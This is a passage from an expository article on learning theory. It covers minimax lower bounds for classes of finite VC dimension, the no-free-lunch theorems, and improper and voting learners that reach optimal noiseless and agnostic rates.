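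The loss usually comes from the next step, which replaces the total variation distance (TV) with something easier to calculate. A common choice is Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of difference that adds up over independent examples. For biased coins, KL is about 2β²n/d, so TV is at most about β√(n/d), and the best resulting constant is 1/8 again. Kontorovich and Pinelis point out that Pinsker's inequality gives suboptimal results, and in this problem it lowers the constant by about a quarter. Audibert's sharper form of the lemma contains the normal tail probability, so it has the right limit, but it subtracts a correction of √β from a probability of 0.45. At β = 0.0752 the correction is 0.27, which removes more than half of the bound.

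Devroye and Lugosi instead used the Hellinger distance. They also placed some of the probability on an extra point whose label is always 0, which lets the adversary set L* to any value below 1/2. The resulting bounds are of order √(L*·d/n), a rate that the learner of Mathiasen and colleagues matches.

Hanneke and Kontorovich apply the same biased-coin argument to sample compression schemes. Such a scheme keeps at most k of its n training examples and rebuilds a classifier from them alone. Their construction divides the inputs into k blocks of about n/k points each. The position of a kept example within its block encodes a string of about log₂(n/k) bits, which determine the labels throughout the block. With k examples, the scheme can thus express every setting of about k·log₂(n/k) bits, and this number replaces d in the biased-coin argument. The scheme can keep only examples that occur in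 the sample, but Hanneke and Kontorovich show that the sample usually contains examples whose positions encode nearly the best labels. The worst-case excess risk is therefore of order √(k·ln(n/k)/n), so compression schemes cannot avoid the logarithmic factor that chaining removes for VC classes.

### The exact minimax risk on d points

Kontorovich and Pinelis go beyond the order of the bound and calculate the minimax risk exactly for the class of all labellings of d points. They allow the adversary to give each point its own probability pᵢ and its own bias βᵢ, and prove that

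M(n) = sup Σᵢ pᵢ · βᵢ · E[e_{Nᵢ}(βᵢ)],

where the supremum runs over all probabilities and biases, and Nᵢ is the number of examples at point i. This is also a lower bound for every other class of VC dimension d.

The formula also explains why the adversary should spread the probability equally. A point with probability p receives about np examples. Whatever its bias, it adds at most about 0.170·p/√(np), or 0.170·√(p/n), to the excess risk. The sum of the √pᵢ is largest when all the pᵢ equal 1/d, and then it is √d. As n/d grows, the minimax risk therefore approaches

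0.16997 · √(d/n),

and the distribution with equal probabilities and the bias 0.752·√(d/n) attains this limit. No other distribution on the d points can make majority vote do noticeably worse.

The limit is a good approximation even for small samples. With two points and the best bias, the same construction gives a constant of 0.1676 for five examples and 0.1697 for fifty. Such precise bounds are hard to prove partly because e_k(β) falls unevenly as k grows. A second label at a point doesn't reduce the chance of error, and neither does a fourth or a sixth. After an odd number of labels, the majority is ahead by at least one vote, so another label can at most produce a tie, and a tie is no more informative than having no labels. Kontorovich and Pinelis handle this by drawing straight lines between the values at k = 0, 1, 3, 5 and so on, which gives a convex function that they can average over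 N.

When the sample is very small (n ≤ d/2), the simplified bound from these straight lines is instead largest at β = 1, where the labels have no noise. Most points have no examples at that size, and the learner has to guess their labels whatever the bias is, so the adversary does best by making each wrong guess add as much excess risk as possible.

How ERM breaks ties matters little in large samples. The worst-case excess risk of any form of ERM on the d points approaches 0.16997·√(d/n), as does that of Kontorovich and Pinelis's exactly optimal learner. The two risks differ by at most order d/n, entirely because of ties.

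These results greatly improve the constants in earlier bounds. Kontorovich and Pinelis start from a theorem in Martin Anthony and Peter Bartlett's 1999 textbook: once n ≥ 12.8d, some distribution makes the excess risk exceed √(d/(320n)) with probability at least 1/64. Sutherland (2024), in *Lower Bounds; No Free Lunch*, quotes the bound with the same two constants. This bound alone implies only that the average excess risk is at least 0.00087·√(d/n), which is nearly 200 times smaller than the true limit.

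Kontorovich and Pinelis raise the probability in the theorem from 1/64 to 0.238 at the same level of excess risk. If the probability stays at 1/64, they instead replace the constant 320 with 41.3, which raises the level of excess risk from 0.0056 to 0.0156 for d = 10 and n = 1000. For the theorem to hold from n ≥ 3d, 0.238 becomes 0.227 and 41.3 becomes 49.6.

Kontorovich and Pinelis start their proof from the average excess risk and use the fact that, on biased coins, the excess risk never exceeds β. If its average is μ, then for any level t below μ it exceeds t with probability at least (μ − t)/(β − t), since otherwise the average would be below μ. A larger β raises the denominator, so the bias that maximises the average doesn't give the best bound on this probability. To obtain 0.238, they use β = 0.331·√(d/n), less than half the bias that maximises the average. With d = 10 and n = 1000,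 the labels then split about 51.7% to 48.3%.

Kontorovich and Pinelis also correct a widely used textbook, *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014) by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David. The book states a bound with 1/8 in place of 320, which would mean an excess risk of √(8d/n), or 0.28 for d = 10 and n = 1000. They found a mistake in the calculation. The proof actually gives 512, which lowers the excess risk by a factor of 64, to 0.0044. The order √(d/n) is unaffected.

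### Fair coins give a large gap but no excess risk

Making every label a fair coin flip maximizes the noise and makes ERM overfit badly, but it isn't the adversary's best choice. With d = 10 and n = 1000, each point has about 100 labels, and by chance one label will usually be more common. Abraham de Moivre found a formula for the average distance between a binomial count and its mean, and *Local binomial expansions with an Appell shift, and the mean absolute deviation* (2026) derives a full series from it. For N fair coin flips, the leading term is √(N/(2π)), or about 4 when N = 100. The majority label at each point therefore appears about 54 times on average, and ERM's training error is about 46%.

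Its risk is 50%, because nothing can predict a fair coin. The generalisation gap is therefore about 0.040, and in general, for large n/d, it is about

√(d/(2πn)) ≈ 0.40 · √(d/n).

But the excess risk with fair coins is exactly zero, because every classifier has risk 1/2 and so L* is also 1/2. The typical 54 to 46 split in a fair-coin sample is close to the true 53.8 to 46.2 split of the hardest biased coins. In both cases the sample has a small majority that may be due to chance, but the learner's choice of label affects the risk only when the coins are biased.

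When β = z√(d/n), a similar calculation gives ERM a gap of about φ(z)·√(d/n), where φ(z) = e^(−z²/2)/√(2π) is the height of the normal curve. The gap is largest for fair coins (β = 0) and falls steadily as the bias grows, to 0.030 at β = 0.0752 and 0.013 at β = 0.15. The excess risk first rises, from 0 for fair coins to 0.017 at β = 0.0752, and then falls to 0.010 at β = 0.15.

Slightly biasing fair coins has a parallel in predicting numbers under squared error. In *Sharper lower bounds on the performance of the empirical risk minimization algorithm*, Lecué and Mendelson (2010) start with a target for which several functions in the class are equally good, then shift it by order 1/√n so that only one of them is best. With at least constant probability, ERM then has excess risk of order 1/√n, and this lower bound grows with the richness of the set of functions that were tied. In the coin example,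 all 2^d labellings are tied until the adversary adds the bias. Lecué and Mendelson's result applies only to ERM, whereas the biased coins give a lower bound for every learner.

The fair-coin example also shows how loose the bound from uniform convergence can be. The proof bounds ERM's excess risk by 2G, where G is the largest gap between training error and true error over the whole class. On these ten points with fair coins, G is about 0.040 on average, so the bound is about 0.08, although the true excess risk is zero. G hardly depends on the bias. With biased coins at β = 0.0752 it is still about 0.040, more than twice the excess risk of 0.017. Even with noiseless labels it is about 0.038, because some points appear in the sample more often than their probability of 1/10 and others less often. Some classifier is wrong on exactly the points that appear too rarely, so its training error is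 lower than its true error. ERM won't choose that classifier, since with 1000 examples it has almost certainly seen the true label of every point. Among the biases the adversary could choose on these points, fair coins produce the largest G, by a narrow margin, even though no learner has any excess risk on them.

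## Which distribution makes the bound tight when labels are noiseless?

The noisy construction labels each point with a biased coin, so even the best classifier sometimes errs. To keep L* = 0, an adversary must instead give every point a fixed label. A learner that remembers its examples can then err only on points it has not seen. With the noisy construction's ten equally likely points, a sample of n = 1000 misses a given point with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶, so this learner would almost never err. The adversary therefore has to make some points so rare that the sample is likely to miss them.

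### One common point and d − 1 rare ones

The adversary chooses d points that the class shatters. It gives d − 1 of them a small probability p each and puts the remaining probability, 1 − (d − 1)p, on the last one. This common point always has label 0. At each rare point, a fair coin flip fixes the label once, before sampling begins. Because the class shatters the points, it contains a classifier that matches all the labels, whatever the outcomes of the flips, so L* = 0.

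All n examples miss a given rare point with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. In that case any learner gets its label wrong half the time. Each mistake adds p to the error. Averaged over the 2^(d−1) labellings, every learner's expected error is therefore at least

((d − 1)/2) · p(1 − p)ⁿ.

A larger p makes each mistake more costly but also makes the learner more likely to see the point. The product is largest at p = 1/(n + 1), and p = 1/n is practically as good. Since (1 − 1/n)^(n−1) is at least 1/e, where e ≈ 2.718 is the base of natural logarithms, p = 1/n gives

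M(n) ≥ ((d − 1)/(2en)) · (1 − 1/n)

whenever n ≥ d − 1. This is the lower bound that Antos and Lugosi set beside the upper bound d/n, which suitable learners achieve.

With d = 10 and n = 1000, the common point has probability 0.991 and each of the nine rare points has probability p = 0.001. Only about nine of the 1000 examples land on rare points, and some land on the same one, so the sample misses 3.3 rare points on average. The learner mislabels half of those, which gives an expected error of about 0.0017, a tenth of the excess risk from biased coins with the same d and n. If the adversary lowers p to 0.0001, the sample misses about eight of the nine rare points, but the error falls to 0.0004 because those points have so little probability. At p = 0.01, the sample almost always contains every point, and the error is about 0.000002.

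Such a distribution can look natural. Suppose a bank accepts a loan application if it contains every required document, and the learner has to find out which of ten documents are required. There are 2¹⁰ possible rules, and d = 10. Suppose also that 99% of applications are complete and that, for each document, one in 1000 applications lacks only that document. A learner that never sees an application without a tax return can't tell whether the bank requires one. The expected error is about 0.0018. This is slightly higher than before because all ten shattered points are now rare, and the complete application is an extra point that every rule accepts.

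The constant 1/(2e), about 0.18, is small because the lower bound has to hold for every class. For some classes, a distribution can force a larger error. Antos and Lugosi describe a result by Haussler and colleagues for thresholds on k separate lines, each with its own unknown cut-off, so the VC dimension is k. Inputs are spread evenly over the lines. With k = 10 and n = 1000, each line gets about 100 examples, and the cut-off lies somewhere in a gap between two neighbouring examples. That gap covers about 2% of the line on average, and a guess at its midpoint mislabels about a quarter of it, so the expected error is about 0.005, or k/(2n). The upper bound d/n is only twice as large. The error comes from the region around each cut-off that the sample leaves unseen, which has probability about 1/n or 2/n, rather than from any single input that is hard to learn.

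### Errors that occur with known probability

Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues (1989), in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, used rare points to bound the probability of a large error and not just its average. They give the common point probability 1 − 8ε and let the d − 1 rare points share the other 8ε. For ε ≤ 1/8 and d ≥ 2, they prove that a learner needs at least

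(d − 1)/(32ε)

examples to keep its error at or below ε with probability 99% on every noiseless distribution.

At that sample size, about (d − 1)/4 examples land on rare points on average. By a standard tail bound, the sample contains at most half of the rare points with probability at least 1 − e^(−1/12) ≈ 0.08. The unseen rare points then have total probability at least 4ε, and guessing their labels gives an average error of at least 2ε. If the learner labels the common point correctly, its error is at most 8ε, so an average of 2ε requires the error to exceed ε with probability at least 1/7. The overall failure probability is therefore at least 0.08 × 1/7, just above 1%.

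The previous best bound, from *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989), was of order ln(1/δ)/ε + d, where the d term did not depend on the accuracy required. In the newer bound, halving ε doubles the number of examples that each dimension requires. This newer bound applies to improper and randomised learners, and to learners with unlimited computing power.

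For AND rules such as the bank's, ERM meets this bound up to a constant factor. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues point out that the logarithm of the number of such rules is proportional to d, so the union bound for finite classes has no ln(n/d) factor. With ten documents and δ = 0.05, the union bound limits ERM's error to 0.0099.

The theorem's constants are loose. With d = 10 and n = 1000, it guarantees only that the error exceeds 0.00028 with probability above 1%. Devroye and Lugosi give each rare point probability 1/n instead of 1/(4n), which raises the guaranteed error to 0.00075 and its probability to 5%. In fact, with nine rare points of probability 0.001 each, a learner that labels unseen points by coin flip mislabels at least one on about 84% of samples, giving an error of at least 0.001.

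*Bandit Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026) applies the same construction to problems with more than two labels where the learner finds out only whether its guess was right. The rare points again share probability 8ε, and the bound has the form A/(32ε), where A is a different measure of the class's richness.

### The price of confidence

A learner that must succeed on all but a fraction δ of samples faces another difficulty, which has nothing to do with d. Blumer and colleagues prove this with two points. Choose two classifiers in the class that agree at a point a and disagree at a point b. Give b probability p and a the rest. The sample misses b with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about δ when

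p = ln(1/δ)/n.

Every example is then a copy of a, with the same label whichever of the two classifiers is true. A deterministic learner predicts the same label at b in both cases, so for one of the classifiers it is wrong at b and has error p with probability about δ. A randomised learner can guess the label at b randomly, but for one of the two classifiers it still fails with probability at least about δ/2, which only changes the constant inside the logarithm.

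With n = 1000 and δ = 0.05, p is 0.003, which is more than the average error from nine rare points. With δ = 10⁻⁶, p is 0.014. The adversary can pick whichever construction is worse for the learner, and the larger of two numbers is at least half their sum, so the best possible guarantee is at least of order (d + ln(1/δ))/n for any class with d ≥ 2. *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (2020) states the equivalent bound on the number of examples, (d + ln(1/δ))/ε up to a constant, and credits it to Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, Blumer and colleagues, and a 1974 book by Vapnik and Chervonenkis.

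### From rare points to biased coins

The hard distribution changes gradually as label noise is added. Devroye and Lugosi's noisy construction also has a common point, and its bound of order √(L*·d/n) applies when L* is above about 2(d − 1)/n, which is 0.018 for d = 10 and n = 1000. Below that level, the construction fixes the probability of each rare point at 8/n and varies only the noise. For the same d and n, the labels at each rare point split about 86 to 14 at L* = 0.01, and the split approaches 100 to 0 as L* approaches zero.

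The bound then has order d/n, as in the noiseless case. Its constant is only about 2 × 10⁻⁷, so the bound is informative about the rate but barely constrains the size of the error.

### Too few examples: the no-free-lunch theorem

When the sample is small compared with d, the adversary doesn't need a common point. Suppose n ≤ d/2 and the distribution is uniform on d shattered points. Even if all the examples are different, they cover at most half of the points. If coin flips fix the labels, every learner errs on half of the rest, so its expected error, averaged over labellings, is at least

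(d − n)/(2d) ≥ 1/4.

For every learner there is therefore some labelling on which its expected error is at least 1/4. Because error never exceeds 1, the learner's error on that labelling is above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7 over the draw of the sample. Yet some other learner has no error on the same labelling, for instance one that ignores the data and always returns the correct classifier. So no learner succeeds on every task that some learner can solve, which is the no-free-lunch theorem of learning theory.

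*No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof. Its central step pairs labellings that differ at a single unseen point. The learner receives the same sample under both labellings, so its prediction at that point is right for exactly one of them. The figure of 1/4 covers the case where the sample has no repeats. Real samples contain repeats, which leave more inputs unseen, so the error in the earlier example of 1000 inputs and 500 examples was 30.3%.

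The rare points create a problem of this kind even when the sample is large. With d = 10 and n = 1000, only about nine of the examples fall on the nine rare points, whose labels are unknown. Sutherland proves a bound of order d/n by applying the no-free-lunch theorem to the rare points alone.

### Wolpert's averages are a different result

David Wolpert's theorems from the 1990s are also called no-free-lunch theorems, but they compare learners by their average error over all possible problems. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with bowls of oatmeal that have three yes/no features. There are eight kinds of bowl, and each is either tasty or not. Once a learner has seen six kinds, four labellings of the remaining two are possible. Any pair of predictions is entirely right under one labelling, half right under two and entirely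 wrong under one, so every learner's average error on the unseen bowls is 1/2.

Wolpert's theorem extends this to random samples and noisy labels. If we average uniformly over all ways to label the inputs, every learner has expected error 1/2 on inputs outside its training set. Wolpert explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that training inputs are left out so that a learner can't distort the comparison by reproducing its data. By this measure, ERM is no better than "anti-ERM", which picks a classifier with the *most* training errors.

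This seems to contradict the guarantee that ERM comes close to the best classifier in a small class, while anti-ERM comes close to the worst. Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain that the labels are random everywhere under Wolpert's average, so every classifier in a small class has a risk close to 1/2, and the best is hardly better than the worst. As with fair coins, ERM then has high risk but almost no excess risk. Leaving out the training inputs doesn't explain the apparent contradiction, because it barely changes the error. Sterkenburg and Grünwald calculate that with 40 yes/no features, equally likely inputs and fewer than a million examples, the expected error on unseen inputs differs from the ordinary risk by less than about one in a million.

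The hard distributions for VC classes also use random labels, but only on points that the class shatters. For each labelling of these points, the class contains a perfect classifier, so all of the learner's error is excess risk. The proof uses the randomness only to show that some labelling is bad for the learner.

Wolpert's conclusion that all learners are equivalent on average depends on weighting problems uniformly. Critics object that this amounts to assuming a world where learning is impossible. Wolpert answered that users of a learning method must justify any other weighting. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the uniform weighting needs justification too, and that nobody has to assign probabilities to possible worlds. They see ERM as a method that takes a class as an input. When ERM fails on some task, the learner that succeeds may be ERM with a better class, and the VC guarantee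 still holds relative to whichever class the user supplied. It seems right to read the learning-theory version of Wolpert's result the same way. It shows that a learner needs some restriction on the possible answers, but not that all ways of using the data are equally good.

### Infinite VC dimension leaves no guarantee

If a class shatters sets of every size, the adversary can find 2n shattered points for any n. Using N > 2n points instead raises the lower bound to (N − n)/(2N), which is 0.495 for n = 1000 and N = 100,000 and approaches 1/2 as N grows. The noiseless minimax risk is therefore 1/2 for every n, as it was for the class of all finite sets of real numbers. Allowing noise can't lower the minimax risk, since the adversary can still choose a noiseless distribution.

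Blumer and colleagues combined this with the upper bound for consistent learners to prove that a class has a distribution-free guarantee that improves with n if and only if its VC dimension is finite (under a mild technical condition). The worst-case error without noise therefore either falls like d/n, up to a logarithm for some learners, or never improves, so no class has an intermediate rate such as 1/ln(n).

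Some natural classes have infinite VC dimension. Convex polygons shatter any number of points on a circle, because the polygon whose corners are the chosen points leaves out all the others. Finite unions of intervals on a line also have infinite VC dimension, but unions of at most s intervals have VC dimension 2s. Blumer and colleagues show that an efficient algorithm can learn any finite union if the sample size may grow with the number of intervals in the true classifier. This guarantee still holds for every distribution of inputs, but no single sample size works for every true classifier.

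A learner may still do well on every fixed distribution, as Antos and Lugosi's learner does for finite sets of real numbers. Learning is much harder for the class of all classifiers. Devroye and Lugosi cite Devroye's earlier theorem that, for any learner and any sequence of positive numbers that falls to zero, however slowly, there is a fixed distribution on which the learner's expected excess risk is at least the smaller of 1/2 and the sequence's nth term for infinitely many n.

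## Which learners reach the optimal rate?

In the noisy case, ERM reaches the optimal rate, as we saw with the biased coins. It remains optimal as long as L* stays above some fixed constant, but it can be suboptimal as L* approaches zero. In the noiseless case, ERM's guarantee exceeds the lower bound of order d/n by a factor of ln(n/d). Chaining removed a similar logarithm from the noisy bound, but no proof can remove this one for every class, because for some classes ERM's error is of order (d/n) ln(n/d).

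### Where ERM loses a logarithm

Suppose there are 200 equally likely inputs and the true label is always 0. The class contains the classifier that labels everything 0, and 200 others that each label a single input 1. Its VC dimension is d = 1. ERM may return any classifier in the class with no training errors, including one that labels an unseen input 1. One form of ERM goes through the inputs in a fixed order and labels only the first unseen one 1. A sample of n = 1000 misses at least one input about 74% of the time, and the error is then 0.005, five times d/n.

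The logarithm comes from the coupon-collector problem, in which it takes about u·ln(u) random draws to see all of u equally likely inputs. The adversary can therefore use about n/ln(n) inputs and still expect the sample to miss one, which gives this form of ERM an error of about ln(n)/n.

Another form of ERM, which answers 0 unless it has seen a 1, makes no errors here. Whether a bad form exists depends on the class's star number. This is the size of the largest set of points for which the class contains a classifier and, for each point, another classifier that disagrees with the first at that point and nowhere else in the set. In the example the star number is 200. For thresholds on a line it is 2, because only the nearest point on each side of the cut-off can change label without another point changing too. For half-spaces in the plane it is infinite, since a line can separate any one point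 on a circle from arbitrarily many others. *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* quotes an earlier result by Hanneke that every form of ERM has a worst-case error of order 1/n if and only if the star number is finite, which is true only of fairly simple classes.

### Why every proper learner can suffer

Choosing the right form of ERM doesn't always help. If we add one more input to the example and remove the classifier that labels everything 0, each of the 201 remaining classifiers assigns the label 1 to exactly one of the 201 inputs. The adversary picks one of these classifiers as the true one, gives probability zero to the input that classifier labels 1, and spreads the probability equally over the other 200 inputs, so every label in the sample is 0.

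A proper learner must label some input 1, and this causes no error only if that input has probability zero. The learner cannot tell the zero-probability input from those the sample missed by chance, of which there are 1.3 on average when n = 1000. If the adversary picks the true classifier at random, a proper learner can only guess among the unseen inputs, so its error is at least 0.005 about 45% of the time. An improper learner that labels every unseen input 0 makes no errors. *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* uses this argument to show that for every d there is a class of VC dimension d on which every proper learner has a worst-case error of order d·ln(n/d)/n.

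In this example, no classifier fits the labelling that is 0 everywhere, but changing any single label makes some classifier fit. The hollow star number is the size of the largest set of points with such a labelling, which is 201 here. For half-spaces it is d + 1. In the plane, for instance, no line separates one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair, but if the label of any one corner changes, some line separates the two labels. Under general conditions on the class, some proper learner has a worst-case error of order 1/n exactly when the hollow star number is finite.

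For half-spaces, one such learner is the support vector machine (SVM), a standard method that separates the two labels with the widest possible margin. In k dimensions, at most k + 1 = d training examples determine the boundary, and deleting any other example leaves it unchanged. Now take n + 1 examples and hold one out at random. The SVM trained on the rest can mislabel the held-out example only if it is one of those d, so the expected error is at most d/(n + 1), with no logarithm. According to a note by Chervonenkis, this bound dates from 1966, but a version that holds with high probability remained open until *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* proved that the error is below

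(2/(n − 2d)) · (d·ln 4 + ln(1/δ))

with probability at least 1 − δ. For d = 10, n = 1000 and δ = 0.05 this is 0.034. The standard bound that covers every form of ERM gives 0.19.

### The one-inclusion graph

Counting held-out mistakes also works for other classes, provided the learner may be improper. David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth showed this in 1994 with the one-inclusion graph. Its nodes are all the labellings of the n training inputs and the test input that the class can produce, and an edge joins two labellings that differ at a single input. The training data give every label except the one at the test input, so either one node matches them and determines the missing label, or two nodes match and an edge joins them.

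The learner directs every edge without regard to which input is the test input, and predicts the label at the end the arrow points to. It is wrong exactly when the arrow points away from the true labelling. If each of the n + 1 inputs were the test input in turn, the number of mistakes would equal the number of arrows leaving the true labelling. All n + 1 inputs come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the test input, and the expected error is this number divided by n + 1.

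With three inputs and threshold classifiers, the nodes are 000, 001, 011 and 111, which form a path. If every arrow points towards 111, at most one arrow leaves each node, so the learner makes at most one mistake in three. In general, the number of edges within any set of nodes is at most d times the number of nodes. Hall's matching theorem then implies that the edges can be directed so that at most d arrows leave each node. The expected error is therefore at most d/(n + 1), or about 0.01 for d = 10 and n = 1000.

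A low average error does not rule out large errors on some samples. An average of 0.01 allows an error of 0.2 on 5% of samples, whereas (d + ln(1/δ))/n is only 0.013 at δ = 0.05. Warmuth conjectured that the graph's predictions are optimal with high probability as well as on average. *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* (2022) refutes this for some choices of arrows. It constructs a graph in which at most d + 1 arrows leave any node, but the predictions have a large error on most training sets of a certain kind. Mathiasen and colleagues note that for such rules the probability of a large error can be as high as the average error allows.

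### Votes among consistent classifiers

A different approach finally gave the optimal rate with high probability. Suppose that a classifier h errs with probability r, and that g is consistent with m further examples that played no part in choosing h. About rm of these examples fall where h errs, and g labels all of them correctly. By ERM's guarantee, applied only to the inputs where h errs, g is wrong on a share of about d·ln(rm/d)/(rm) of them. The two classifiers therefore err together with probability of order

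d·ln(rm/d)/m.

If r is already of order d/m, the logarithm is a constant. Hans Ulrich Simon used this argument in 2015 to bound the error of a majority vote among classifiers trained on separate data sets, and reduced the extra factor to one that grows extremely slowly.

Hanneke removed it by letting the training sets overlap. His learner divides the sample into quarters and builds three groups of classifiers. All three groups share the first quarter, and each leaves out a different one of the others. Within each group, the learner splits the shared quarter again in the same way, and so on. With 1,024 examples this produces 243 classifiers, each trained on about two thirds of the data. If the overall vote is wrong at some input, the vote within at least one group is wrong there, and so are at least a quarter of the classifiers in the other two groups. Those classifiers were fitted to a quarter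 of the data that the wrong group never used, so the argument about joint errors applies. The recursion supplies the small r, because each group's own vote already has an error of the right order. The result is an error of at most

(1800/(n + 1)) · (d + ln(18/δ))

with probability at least 1 − δ, which matches the lower bound of order (d + ln(1/δ))/n.

Larsen (2022), in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, proved that bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, also reaches the optimal rate. Bagging draws random samples with replacement from the training set, runs ERM on each and takes a majority vote. Larsen's proof requires only 18·ln(2n/δ) such samples. For a million examples and δ = 0.05, that is 316 classifiers, against about 57,000 for Hanneke's learner.

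Hanneke's proof doesn't carry over to bagging, because a few dozen random samples together contain nearly all of the data and leave almost none independent of them. Larsen instead compares bagging with a vote over the classifiers trained on every possible random sample, which no one could compute. Bagging's error is at most 1/n plus the probability that at most two thirds of the classifiers in that vote are right, and this probability is of order (d + ln(1/δ))/n.

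According to *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (2026), the proofs for these voting methods rely on training each classifier on a constant fraction of the sample. This takes a lot of computation if ERM is slow on large data sets. *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning* (Høgsgaard, 2025) describes an optimal learner that runs ERM on only 550d examples at a time, however large n is. It uses boosting, which repeatedly refits a classifier with more weight on the examples that earlier ones got wrong.

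### Three classifiers are enough

The simplest vote splits the sample into three equal blocks, finds a consistent classifier for each block and takes the majority. Work in 2024 by Aden-Ali and colleagues showed that its expected error is of order d/n, but their bound for unlucky samples had an extra doubly logarithmic factor, which they conjectured was unnecessary. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, proved the conjecture: with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

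10⁷ · (d + ln(1/δ))/n.

The majority vote is wrong on an input only if at least two of the three classifiers are wrong there. Its error is therefore at most the sum of the three pairwise overlaps, where the overlap of two classifiers is the probability that both are wrong on a fresh input.

Let m = n/3 be the block size, and let p(x) be the probability that a classifier trained on a random block errs at x. The blocks are independent, so two classifiers trained on different blocks both err at x with probability p(x)². Their expected overlap is the average of p(X)² over a random input X, and to bound it, the proof has to show that p(X) is rarely large.

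Let G be the set of inputs where p(x) exceeds some level a, and let β be the probability of G. On average over blocks, the classifier errs on more than a share a of G. But a block contains about βm examples from G, and the classifier is right on all of them, so ERM's ordinary guarantee limits its error within G. Both can hold only if β is small, and working out the constants gives

P(p(X) > a) ≤ (160/(am)) · (d·ln(e/a) + 1).

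The average of p(X)² is the integral of 2a·P(p(X) > a) over a from 0 to 1. The a in 2a cancels the 1/a in the bound, and the integral of ln(e/a) is 2. The expected overlap is therefore at most 320(2d + 1)/m, with no logarithm of n. For a single classifier we would need the average of p(X), whose integral has no factor of a to cancel the 1/a, so the same calculation leaves logarithmic factors.

High-probability bounds require the same control over unlucky samples. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy consider q test inputs at once, where q is about ln(1/δ). The average of the overlap's qth power is the probability that both classifiers err on all q inputs. They add the inputs one at a time to show that this probability is at most (62,400(d + q)/m)^q. An overlap several times larger than 62,400(d + q)/m then has probability at most about e^(−q), which is about δ.

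In the example with 200 inputs, each block has about 333 examples and misses about 38 inputs, so the form of ERM that labels the first unseen input 1 has an error of 0.005 when trained on any one block. The vote errs only when two of the three classifiers pick the same input, which happens about 28% of the time. Its expected error is about 0.0014, compared with 0.0037 for a single classifier trained by the same rule on all 1000 examples.

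*The optimal information complexity of VC learning* (2026) uses a different argument to obtain the optimal noiseless rate for a randomised majority of five. It measures how much the classifier's errors reveal about which examples were in the training set, and bounds this information by a constant times d.

### One bound for every level of noise

Real problems often lie between the two cases, with a best classifier that errs on 1% of inputs, say. The best possible bound on the excess risk is then of order

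√(L*(d + ln(1/δ))/n) + (d + ln(1/δ))/n.

When L* = 0, only the second term remains, and when L* is a positive constant, the first term dominates. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning*. A class whose best classifier errs on one in a trillion inputs is practically noiseless, yet its general bound is of order √(d/n), the same as when L* = 1/3. In the finer bound, the noise term exceeds d/n only when n is more than a trillion times d.

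ERM misses this bound by a factor of up to √ln(1/L*) in the first term, and by ln(n/d) in the second. Hanneke and colleagues proved that, on some classes, every proper learner again incurs the extra factor in the first term. Their example uses about d/L* inputs. Each classifier in the class labels exactly d of them 0, while the true label is always 1. The adversary makes d of the inputs slightly less likely than the rest. The best classifier labels these d inputs 0, so its error L* is their total probability.

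With d = 10 and L* = 0.01, a proper learner has to find the ten rarest of about 1000 inputs. Its best strategy is to choose the ten that appear least often in the sample, but some of the 990 ordinary inputs will also be scarce by chance. This lets the adversary hide a larger difference than if the learner had to compare only two inputs, which adds the factor √ln(1/L*), here about 2.1. An improper learner can answer 1 everywhere and make no errors.

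Hanneke and colleagues built the first learner that provably beats ERM in the noisy case. It searches for two near-optimal classifiers that disagree unusually often. Exactly one of them errs wherever they disagree, so they must err less often than L* where they agree. The learner repeats the search on the inputs where they agree, which become easier to classify each time. Finally, it runs ERM separately on the last region of agreement and on all other inputs. If no such pair exists, the near-optimal classifiers are all so alike that ERM doesn't incur the extra factor. The first term of the resulting bound is optimal, but the second contains an extra ln⁵(n/d). For d = 10 and a million examples, the second term is about 2 before any constants, so the result is useful only for very large samples or as a step towards a better one.

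Mathiasen and colleagues completed the bound in August 2026. Their learner is improper, and it needs to know neither L* nor δ. It returns to the one-inclusion graph, but with noise the true labels may form a pattern that no classifier in the class produces. The graph must therefore contain all 2ⁿ labellings of n inputs. For each labelling v, let ρ be the fewest mistakes that any classifier in the class makes on it. They direct the edges so that the number of arrows leaving v is at most

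ρ + 120√(dρ) + 7202d.

Dividing by n shows that the held-out error rate is at most the best training error in the class plus terms of the right order. Philip Long's earlier construction had 15ρ in place of ρ, the best classifier's error rate. The factor of 15 matters little when ρ is tiny, but if the best classifier errs on 10% of examples, the 15ρ term alone is 150%, which makes the bound useless.

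To reduce the coefficient to one, the proof picks a random half of the inputs and finds the classifier in the class that best fits v on that half. For an input outside the half, it computes how often this classifier disagrees with v. Two neighbouring labellings differ at only one input. When the half excludes that input, both labellings give the same classifier, which is wrong there for exactly one of them. The proof can therefore split each edge between its two ends in proportion to how often the classifier is wrong for each. The shares at v add up to twice the expected number of mistakes outside the half, which is at most ρ plus a fluctuation that chaining controls. Hall's theorem then converts the shares into a single direction for each edge.

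This rule is good only on average, so the learner needs two more steps. First, it applies the rule to growing training sets, from about a third of the sample to about two thirds, and averages the predictions. Each new example serves as a test of the rule fitted to the examples before it, which limits the chance of a run of bad rules. The learner then uses the last third of the sample to choose how high the average must be to predict 1. A plain majority vote could double the risk, which doesn't affect the rate when L* = 0 but could raise the risk to about 0.6 when L* = 0.3.

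The result is similar for more than two labels, but the best rate depends on two measures of the class's richness, one in each term. Li and colleagues found this rate at every L*, up to logarithmic factors.

### When noise comes only from a poor class

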